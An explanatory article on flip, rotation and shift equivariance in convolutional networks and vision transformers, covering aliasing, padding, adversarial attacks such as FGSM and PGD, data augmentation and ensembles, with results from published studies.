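# Flips, rotations and shifts in convolutional networks, and what they mean for adversarial examples

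## What do equivariance, invariance and adversarial perturbation mean?

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images, or processes other data laid out on a grid, by sliding small filters over them. A filter is a small block of numbers called weights, often three by three. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from all positions form a new grid, the feature map. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the feature map, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It repeats these steps over many layers, and the last layers reduce the feature maps to one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels, is small over a large set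 of labelled images.

Because a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, people expect it to recognise a cat in the left corner of an image as readily as one in the right. Kunihiko Fukushima held that the final response of his neocognitron, the forerunner of today's convolutional networks, did not change at all when a pattern moved, as Azulay and Weiss recount in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). How far this is true depends on what counts as moving an image and what counts as no change.

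### Moving an image on a pixel grid

Some operations only rearrange an image's pixels. A horizontal flip moves each pixel to the mirrored column of its row. Rotating a square image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves each pixel to exactly one position on the grid. A circular shift moves every pixel by a whole number of rows (Δh) and columns (Δw), and pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. In an image with H rows and W columns, the pixel at position (h, w) after the shift is the one that was at ((h − Δh) mod H, (w − Δw) mod W). All these operations preserve every pixel value and can be reversed exactly.

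When an image is rotated by any other angle, such as 45 degrees, most pixels land between the cells of the grid. Software has to estimate the new values, usually by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This blurs the image, and the corners of the turned square fall outside the frame. *REViT* (2026), which presents an image classifier with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry, identifies interpolation as the likely source of the errors that remain in a network whose symmetry is exact in theory. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) tests the effect of rotation without a network by comparing the raw pixels before and after rotation with linear CKA, a similarity score that rearranging the pixels does not affect. The dissimilarity was exactly zero at the quarter turns and a little over 0.0001 elsewhere. The network's own error was about three times as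 large, but both figures fell to zero on a finer grid, so the network's apparent failure at these angles came from sampling. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, avoid the problem by testing only rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

Shifting an image by whole pixels keeps the remaining values intact, but a strip drops off one edge and the gap at the other must be filled. For this reason, Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses circular shifts on small images. These move the strip to the opposite edge, so any loss of symmetry must come from the network. For larger photographs, Zhang cuts two slightly offset crops from a bigger picture. Azulay and Weiss also try shrinking the photograph and moving it around inside a black frame, which cuts nothing off but adds an unusual border.

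Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel also requires interpolation, or a second photograph. McGreivy and Hakim (2022) give a small example in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*. A four-pixel camera photographs a one-dimensional scene, dark on the left and bright on the right, as (0, 0, 1, 1). After the scene moves by half a pixel, the photograph is (0, 0, 0.5, 1). Their edge-detecting layer returns (0, 1, 0, 0) for the first picture but only zeros for the second, so it no longer detects the edge even though the scene has only moved.

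### Equivariance and invariance

Combining flips, quarter turns and circular shifts gives further transformations of the same kind, and each transformation has an inverse. A set of transformations with these properties is called a symmetry group, and the versions of an image that the group produces are the image's orbit. Most images have an orbit of eight versions under flips and quarter turns. Rotations by arbitrary angles form a group in the continuous plane but not on pixels, where turning an image 30 degrees and back blurs it.

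A function f is equivariant to a transformation T if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way: f(Tx) = T'f(x). T' can differ from T because the output may be a different kind of object from the input. Invariance is the special case in which T' does nothing, so the output stays the same: f(Tx) = f(x). *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) points this out and also explains why a network should not become invariant too early. If a layer detected eyes, a nose and a mouth but discarded their positions, the network could not determine whether they were arranged as a face. The usual design therefore keeps the inner layers equivariant and makes only the final output invariant.

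A small example shows how this works. The signal has six pixels, with its ends joined in a circle, and the filter has weights (−1, 2, 0). The response at each position is twice the value of the pixel there minus the value of its left-hand neighbour.

| Signal | Response of the filter | Mean response after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| original: (0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 5, −3, 0, 0) | 7/6 |
| shifted by one: (0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 5, −3, 0) | 7/6 |
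| shifted by four: (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (5, −3, 0, 0, 0, 2) | 7/6 |
| flipped: (0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 6, −1, −1) | 1 |

Convolution commutes with circular shifts whatever the weights, which means that shifting the signal shifts the response by the same amount, even across the join. The response at position i is the sum of w(k)·x(i + k) over the three offsets k = −1, 0, 1. If every pixel moves t places to the right, x(i + k) becomes x(i + k − t), and the sum is the old response at position i − t.

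Averaging the response over all positions then gives invariance, because a shift reorders the numbers in the response without changing their mean. This is true whether the average is taken before or after the ReLU. Azulay and Weiss give this argument for any stack of convolutional layers that ends in such an average. The argument holds only if no layer discards positions and the borders wrap around, and real networks usually break both conditions.

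The filter is not equivariant to flips, because it uses each value's left-hand neighbour, and a flip moves that neighbour to the right. The flip of the original response is (0, 0, −3, 5, 2, 0), but the response to the flipped signal is (0, 0, 0, 6, −1, −1), and no shift turns one into the other. The mean after the ReLU drops from 7/6 to 1, so the flip also changes the final score. Without the ReLU the two means would be equal, because the mean of a linear response depends only on the sum of the weights and the mean of the signal.

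One way to make the output flip with the input is to use a symmetric filter such as (−1, 2, −1), which gives (−1, −1, 5, −3, 0, 0) for the original signal and the mirror image for the flipped one. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) extends this to whole networks. If every filter is left-right symmetric and the last step pools over all positions, an image and its flipped copy get identical class probabilities. But no single filter can then distinguish left from right.

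The other way is to keep the lopsided filter and add its mirror image, (0, 2, −1), to the filter bank. On the flipped signal, the mirrored filter returns (0, 0, −3, 5, 2, 0), which is the first filter's output on the original signal, flipped. After the ReLU, the two means are 7/6 and 1 for the original signal, and 1 and 7/6 for the flipped one. The means swap places, so a later layer that adds them gets 13/6 both times. Cohen and Welling prove a corresponding result for rotations. The whole stack of feature maps is equivariant if it contains all the rotated copies of the filter, even though no single map is equivariant on its own. Group convolution builds those copies into the architecture.

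Trained networks learn some equivariance to flips and rotations without being designed for it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They found curve detectors in ten orientations and, in the middle layers, many horizontally flipped pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. Later layers combine left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one detector that responds to both. The rotated and flipped copies match only approximately, and some families of features are missing copies.

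The common way to encourage such pairs is data augmentation, training on transformed copies of the images with unchanged labels. This favors assigning the same label to an image and its transformed copy, but it does not force the weights to be symmetric.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. If x is the original image and δ is the alteration, then δ is an adversarial perturbation when the network gives x + δ a wrong label and the size of δ stays within some limit ε. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular label the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. Because the difficulty varies so much with the target, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports targeted attacks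 for the easiest, the hardest and a randomly chosen target.

The two most common measures of a perturbation's size are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of 1 in both norms, and anyone can see it. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 1/255 gives a larger L2 norm, about 1.5, but an L-infinity norm of only 0.004, and no viewer would notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such norm is a perfect measure of what people see.

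Flipping a perturbation, rotating it by a quarter turn or shifting it circularly doesn't change its size in either norm. But moving the image itself can change pixel values a lot. The one-step shift in the table above changes one pixel by 3, the full height of the signal. Attacks that only move the image, called spatial attacks, therefore fall outside the usual limits on pixel changes, even if they look harmless.

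Attackers mostly find perturbations with the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and how fast. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each value may change by at most ε, the score rises most when the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn, so the effect grows with n even though the limit per value stays the same. With 150,528 values, an ε of 1/255 and an average magnitude of 0.01, the score rises by almost 6.

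Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same recipe to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where L is the loss and y the correct label. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, a standard network of the time misclassified 89.4% of the images made in this way. The targeted version steps downhill on the loss for the desired label t instead, x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t)).

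A single gradient step is inaccurate because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of length α and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the permitted region around x, PGD projects the result back to the nearest permitted point. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. It ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients alone would hardly do better, and PGD became the standard test.

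Attacking a network can prove that it is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because an attack that fails may just be weak. Carlini and Wagner showed this with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks succeeded against it every time. Researchers have since asked for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

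At each step of adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the current images to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and FGSM does so in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to reduce the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same size left it near 90%. They also note that ordinary data augmentation uses images likely to turn up in the test set, such as shifted ones, whereas adversarial images hardly ever arise naturally and are used to expose flaws in the network.

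### Three meanings of "invariant"

Real networks are rarely exactly invariant, so researchers usually measure how close they come by their consistency, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after a transformation. For shifts, Zhang gives the network each image at two random offsets and counts how often the two labels agree. A consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing which transformations were tested. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) tests an earlier shift-invariant design that was almost 100% consistent under whole-pixel shifts, and finds it only slightly better than an unmodified network under shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

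Many studies report only the accuracy on transformed images, which is a weaker measure than consistency. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists ten works that do this and calls the method indirect. Suppose a network classifies 80% of the test images correctly and also 80% of their flipped copies. If it makes the same mistakes on the same images, its consistency is 100%. If the mistakes fall on entirely different images, the label changes on 40% of them and consistency is only 60%, although the accuracy is the same. A network that never changes its label, however, must have the same accuracy on both sets. It can still be inaccurate, since a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly consistent.

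An average over fixed transformations can also hide how much an attacker would gain by choosing among them. If each of the eight possible one-pixel moves changes the label on 5% of images, then the share of images whose label changes under at least one move could be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

A network can give an image and its flipped copy the same label but different scores. For example, it may give "cat" a probability of 0.90 on the image and 0.51 on the copy. The score margin, the lead of the top class over the runner-up, is much narrower on the copy, so a much smaller perturbation may be enough to change the label. Azulay and Weiss therefore report the average change in the top probability alongside the share of changed labels. Deng and colleagues propose a combined index, which is zero when the labels differ and otherwise the geometric mean of the two confidences. The index rises with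 confidence as well as invariance, so a network that gives the same label with a confidence of 0.4 both times scores only 0.4.

In the strictest sense, a score f is invariant to a transformation T if f(Tx) = f(x) for every possible input x. If T only rearranges pixels, this also means that the gradient at the transformed image is the transformed gradient, ∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x). *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) proves this for all orthogonal transformations, which include flips, quarter turns and circular shifts. By the chain rule, differentiating both sides of f(Tx) = f(x) gives Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x), and multiplying both sides by T cancels Tᵀ because T is orthogonal.

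If a network is invariant to flips on every possible input, FGSM on the flipped image produces exactly the flipped perturbation, and so does PGD if both runs start from matching points. An adversarial image x + δ also keeps its wrong label when flipped, because it is one of those inputs. Consistency on ordinary test images guarantees neither property, because the network can still give different predictions for an image and its flip once an attacker has altered the pixels.

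## Why does a convolutional network change its answer when the image shifts?

Standard image classifiers break both conditions for exact invariance to circular shifts. They downsample their feature maps to save computation, and they pad the borders with zeros. Some older ones also end in layers with separate weights for each position. Nonlinear functions such as the ReLU cause further errors when the image shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

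### Subsampling

Large feature maps take a lot of computation, so networks shrink them in stages. A layer with a stride of two keeps only every second position in each direction. This is often a max-pooling layer, which replaces each small block of values with the largest one.

Max-pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal one step to the left, with the first value wrapping around to the end, gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. No shift turns one result into the other. The average has also doubled from 0.5 to 1, so averaging at the end of the network does not remove the difference.

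Max-pooling can be split into two steps, and the second causes the change. The first step takes the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour at all eight positions, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. When the signal shifts, this output shifts with it. The second step, the stride, discards half of the values. Before the shift, the layer keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, which are 0, 1, 0, 1. After the shift, it keeps the other four, which are all 1.

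This is an example of aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely for its fine detail. According to the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. A layer that keeps every second position can therefore represent only patterns that repeat every four positions or more slowly. The sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 contains a faster pattern. It is the sum of a constant 3/4, a slow wave (−1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and a fast wave (−1/4, 1/4) that repeats every two positions. The fast wave equals −1/4 at every odd position and 1/4 at every even position, so subsampling turns it into a constant. This changes the average from 3/4 to 1/2 if the layer keeps the odd positions, or to 1 if it keeps the even ones.

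Azulay and Weiss derive a condition for invariance from the theorem. They call a feature map r shiftable if its value at any position x follows by interpolation from the values at the kept positions xᵢ:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is the interpolating function. Summing both sides over all x shows that the total over all positions is a constant times the total over the kept positions. The first total does not change when the image shifts, so the second does not either. A detector that responds only when an eye lies exactly at the centre of its filter fails this condition. With a stride of two, it responds to an eye on an even pixel and misses the same eye on an odd one. A detector with a broader response can pass.

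Some shifts only move the pooled result, whatever the feature maps contain. If the signal above moves by two steps, the pooled result is 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the old result moved by one. In a network with several strides, exact invariance is certain only for shifts that are multiples of the strides' product. ResNet-50 halves its resolution five times, so its total stride is 32 and a 224 by 224 image ends as a 7 by 7 map. Even with borders that wrap around, only circular shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in both directions are sure to leave its output unchanged. That is 49 of the 50,176 possible shifts, or one in 1,024. A shift of 16 pixels is still a whole step after four halvings, but only half a step after the fifth. For InceptionResNetV2, with a total stride of 60, Azulay and Weiss put the share at one in 3,600. Other shifts may leave the label unchanged, but the architecture doesn't guarantee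 it.

Azulay and Weiss also have experimental evidence that subsampling causes this. They trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of existing networks and shifted the image by one pixel. The prediction changed less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones, which come after more subsampling. They then trained two small networks, one with subsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Both reached an accuracy of about 80%, but the one without subsampling was fully invariant to shifts, even for image sizes that were not in its training data. This design requires too much computation for large images.

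### Borders

A three-by-three filter centred on an edge pixel extends one pixel beyond the image. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, a practice called zero padding. The filter can respond differently to an object next to these zeros than to the same object in the middle of the image, and a network can learn to use the difference.

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) placed identical patches in the top-left corner of some images and the bottom-right corner of others. They trained a network with a single five-by-five filter, followed by a maximum over all positions, to classify the corner. An invariant network could only guess, but this one classified every image correctly. A one-dimensional filter with weights (0, 0, 1) shows how this is possible. It copies each value one place to the left, so (0, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), and the maximum is 1. In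 (1, 0, 0, 0), the 1 moves past the edge and is lost, so the maximum is 0. If the border wrapped around, the 1 would reappear on the right and both maxima would be 1.

The border's effect reaches far into the image because each value in a deep layer depends on a large region of pixels. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the corner task with small photographs surrounded by increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18 could still classify the location 128 pixels from the edge, which is farther than the 112-pixel maximum distance to the nearest edge in a 224 by 224 image. A network whose outputs each depend on only 33 by 33 pixels failed far from the border. Filters from ordinary ImageNet training carried location information further than random filters did.

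Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in the feature maps of two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze both networks and trained one small convolutional layer on top to produce the same target for every image, a gradient from the left edge to the right. The layer learned almost nothing from raw pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.01 between its output and the target. The correlation was 0.74 when the layer used VGG16's features and 0.93 when it used ResNet-152's. On completely black images, whose content gives no clue to position, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.99. When they removed the zero padding from VGG16, its correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38.

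A follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that a network without padding cannot encode position. An experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert seems to contradict this. They trained networks to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this placement and the other swapped it.

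| Border handling | Accuracy, same placement | Accuracy, swapped placement |
|---|---|---|
| no padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The network without padding relied entirely on position. Both findings can still be true. Without padding, each value in a feature map depends only on the pixels beneath it, so it contains no information about its own location. But fewer filter positions cover a pixel near the edge than a pixel in the middle, so the pooled result still depends on where an object is. The wider zero padding in the last row removes this difference by letting every weight of the filter pass over every pixel.

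Position can also be useful. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, for example, and Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use location where it truly separates the classes. Islam, Jia and Bruce found that removing the padding from VGG16 nearly halved its score at labelling each pixel of an image, from 23.1% to 12.3%.

For ordinary classification, Kayhan and van Gemert compared the border's effect with that of subsampling. They trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on each image at two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. ResNet-18 gave both versions the same label 86.4% of the time. Wider padding and blurring before subsampling helped about equally, raising this to 88.4% and 88.3% respectively. Using both raised it to 90.0%, which still left nearly three quarters of the label changes.

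### Fully connected layers

Older classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG16 pass the last feature map to a fully connected layer instead of averaging it over positions. This layer has a separate weight for every value at every position. In VGG16, the last map has 7 by 7 positions and 512 channels, or 25,088 values, and each value has its own weight for each of the layer's 4,096 outputs.

If the image moves by 32 pixels, the total stride of VGG16, the network's convolutional layers return the same map shifted by one cell, apart from effects at the border. The fully connected layers then multiply each value by a different weight, so even a shift that is a multiple of the total stride can change the answer. Later designs, including ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, replaced most of the fully connected layers with a global average. Kayhan and van Gemert note that fully connected layers also made networks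 large and hard to train.

### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

Cameras and objects rarely move by a whole number of pixels. McGreivy and Hakim's edge detector no longer found an edge after a half-pixel shift, even though it used no subsampling. They attribute this to the information lost when a photograph reduces a continuous scene to pixels. But their scene had a perfectly sharp edge, which is too fine for any pixel grid to represent.

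Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, start from an easier case, in which the scene contains no detail too fine for the pixels. The sampling theorem then makes it possible to compute a half-pixel shift exactly, and convolution commutes with it. Nonlinear functions still do not. Take a cosine wave that repeats every four pixels:

| | Pixel values | After ReLU | Mean after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
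| original | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| shifted by half a pixel | 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 | 0.35 |

For the continuous wave, the mean after the ReLU would be about 0.32 wherever the wave started. The ReLU cuts off the lower half of the wave, leaving sharp corners that contain frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent. This causes aliasing even though no layer has discarded any positions.

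The same problem affects whole-pixel shifts in any network with subsampling. After a layer with a stride of two, moving the image by one pixel moves the feature map by half a cell. Azulay and Weiss take a row of zeros with a single 1, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and keep every second value. The result is (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0), depending on where the 1 was. Both add up to 8, as the sampling theorem predicts. But a threshold that sets every value below 5 to zero turns the first into (0, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0, 6, 0, 0). Blurring before subsampling, the basis of Zhang's anti-aliased networks, therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

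### How often does a one-pixel change flip the prediction?

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 from the Keras software library, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. They drew 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set and changed each by one pixel in four ways.

For the crop test, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally. For the other three tests, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed it at random in a 224 by 224 frame. They then moved it one pixel in a black frame, moved it one pixel in a frame filled with colours extended from the photograph, or left it in place and enlarged it by one pixel. Unlike an attacker, they did not search for harmful changes.

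| Network | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

Many of these changes involved more than a slight shift between two nearly tied classes. The probability of the top class changed by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points in the crop test and 3 to 9 points in the black-frame test.

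In the Keras versions, the newer ResNet50 changed its label almost three times as often as the older VGG16, even though only ResNet50 averages over positions. Azulay and Weiss connect this with sharper feature maps. The final maps of VGG16 are blurred, and in the example they show, the sum of the map values stays roughly constant as the image moves. The final maps of the newer networks respond when the object is at one position and hardly at all when it is at another. But in the PyTorch versions, the gap between older and newer networks almost disappears. The two copies of ResNet50 have the same architecture, but one changes its label more than twice as often as the other in the crop test. Training or image preparation must therefore matter too, and the evidence that newer designs are inherently less stable is weak.

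All these networks had trained on random crops, so an image and its one-pixel shift were equally likely to appear in training. To find out why this did not prevent the label from changing, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, even in the crop test. ImageNet photographs are heavily biased towards certain positions and sizes of their subjects. For example, almost all of its Tibetan terriers appear in close-up with the face in the centre. The shrunken photographs in the black frame are unlike anything in the training set, which fits their higher failure rate. When Azulay and Weiss embedded photographs at close to full size instead, the failure rate fell to about 10%.

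### Newer networks

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer models with a more natural shift. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, took a 224 by 224 crop and then moved the crop window. A strip of the scene leaves on one side and a new strip enters on the other, as when a camera turns slightly. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every crop.

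Besides ResNet50, their models include ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network; OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images; DINOv2, trained on a large collection of images without labels; and AFC, the network from *Alias-Free Convnets*, which is invariant to circular shifts by design. Their stricter measure uses the model's internal description of the image instead of its label. They found the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class and checked whether the shift changed which image that was. This matters for systems that use the description but not the label.

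| Model | Same label, 1 pixel | Same label, 9 pixels | Same nearest neighbour, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 91.6% | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 95.9% | 84.8% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 96.6% | 96.5% |

The abstract of *Lost in Translation* reports that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, but this figure counts images whose nearest neighbour changes under the worst available one-pixel shift. A random one-pixel shift changed the label of only 5.6% of images for OpenCLIP and 2.4% for DINOv2. ResNet50's 5.5% is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version in their crop test. ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 change their labels less than half as often as ResNet50, but OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet50 despite being trained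 on two billion images. Shifman and Weiss conclude that large datasets alone do not produce invariance. AFC is the most stable at one pixel, but at nine pixels it is barely ahead of ConvNeXt-L, because its guarantee does not cover new content entering the frame.

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines the lists through weighted averages whose weights depend on the content. Michaeli and Soudry point out that cutting an image into 16-pixel patches amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. Standard vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position, so even a shift by a whole patch can change the result. When Shifman and Weiss moved the image sideways, DINOv2's probability for the correct class rose and fell repeatedly, which they attribute to the patches.

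Michaeli and Soudry measured two sizes of XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, under random circular shifts of ImageNet photographs. The smaller model kept its label for 83.7% of images under whole-pixel shifts and 82.0% under half-pixel shifts. The larger model kept its label for 91.4% and 89.8%. These figures are lower than Shifman and Weiss's, but the two sets are not directly comparable because circular shifts join opposite edges of the photograph and create an unnatural seam. The results also depended on the task. After further training on CIFAR-10, both models kept their label for about 98% of images under whole-pixel shifts. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 89.4% for the smaller model and 87.4% for the larger.

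Ordinary convolutional networks show the same dependence on the task. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) report that four standard ResNets kept their label for 89.0% to 91.9% of shifted CIFAR-10 images, while a ResNet-18 did so for 84.4% of shifted CIFAR-100 images. They do not give the size of the shifts. Michaeli and Soudry's CIFAR-10 scores may be higher partly because they used 224-pixel images, where a one-pixel shift is a seventh as large, relative to the picture, as in a 32-pixel image.

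Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, are also sensitive to shifts. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images circularly by up to 16 pixels to the left or right, in steps of four. Across five open models, a single shift changed 4% to 8% of answers on average, and at least one of the shifts changed the answer for 11% to 24% of images. In a test on 560 images, at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both of these models are several generations old, so these figures may not hold for current models.

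For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the open models, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of questions that involved counting, but only 14% of those about the overall scene. When asked whether an image showed two monarch butterflies, the model answered "yes", but after a shift of two pixels it answered "no". The probability of its answer swung widely from one shift to the next, so "yes" and "no" were not nearly tied. Across the benchmark, however, stable answers tended to come with high confidence. When the model gave the same answer for every altered version of an image, including rotated and rescaled ones, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 79% overall.

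## What does training on flipped, rotated and shifted images teach a network?

Data augmentation works with any architecture, and nearly every image classifier is trained with it. At each training step, the software picks a batch of images, transforms each one at random, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the transformed images.

### The average loss over an orbit

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show what this procedure minimises. If each transformation g comes at random from a symmetry group G, the training steps follow, on average, the gradient of

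L̄(θ, x, y) = average over all g in G of L(θ, gx, y),

where θ stands for the weights. This is the average loss over the image's orbit. For flips, it is half the loss on the image plus half the loss on its mirror image.

This average favors invariance. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on a photograph and 0.51 on its flip. The correct class's score is then 2.20 higher than the other class's on the photograph and 0.04 higher on the flip, and the average loss (−log p) is 0.39. If the network gave both versions the average lead of 1.12, the probability would be 0.75 on each and the average loss would be 0.28. The usual classification loss is convex in the scores, so replacing the scores across an orbit with their average never increases the average loss.

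Once the network is confident, evening out the two leads barely reduces the loss. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99, the leads differ by slightly more than in the first case, but making them equal would reduce the loss by only 0.002, compared with 0.11.

The loss also depends only on the network's output at the training images and their transformed copies. For example, suppose a flip swaps the two pixels of an image (a, b). If the only training image is (1, 0), augmentation adds (0, 1). The score a² + b equals 1 on both images, as does the invariant score a + b, so the two scores have the same loss. But a² + b is not invariant, since it equals 0.25 on the unseen image (0.5, 0) and 0.5 on its flip.

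The gradients don't match either. The gradient of a² + b is (2, 1) at the training image and (0, 1) at its flip, whereas an invariant score would have the gradient (1, 2) at the flip. If an attacker lowers the score on the training image by moving it a small distance against (2, 1), the flipped perturbation lowers the score on the flipped image by only two fifths as much. Real networks train on far more images, which limits such mismatches, but the augmented loss never penalises them directly.

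Augmentation can improve accuracy even if the network does not become invariant. A training set might happen to show most of its dogs facing left, and averaging over flips removes this accident. For any quantity f computed from a random image X, such as the loss, Chen and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var over g of f(gX)],

where f̄ is the average of f over the orbit. Averaging keeps the mean and removes the last term. The result assumes that every transformed image is exactly as likely to occur as the original. If this holds only roughly, averaging also introduces a bias, and augmentation can do more harm than good.

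### Averaging many networks

Theory gives little assurance that augmentation makes a single network symmetric. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) notes that earlier proofs mostly cover linear models and networks without activation functions. Theoretical results are much stronger for deep ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights.

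*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if it trains on every transformed copy of every image. This holds throughout training, even before the first step, and for every input, including random noise. The individual networks are generally not equivariant. The proof assumes a finite group, such as flips or quarter turns, and a squared-error loss.

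Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the need for infinite width. Their argument is easiest to follow for flips:

1. For every random set of starting weights, there is an equally likely set in which every filter is mirrored.
2. The mirrored network gives an image x the output that the original network gives the flipped image.
3. The augmented loss is the same for both networks, so gradient descent moves their weights along mirrored paths, and they remain mirror images of each other.
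4. If f is the original network, the average output of the pair is ½(f(x) + f(flipped x)), which is the same for an image and its flip.

If training flips images at random instead of using both versions every time, the result still holds for the average over all possible training runs, because each sequence of flips is as likely as its mirrored sequence. The starting weights must come from a symmetric distribution, such as the usual Gaussian, and the architecture must allow the mirrored version of every layer it allows.

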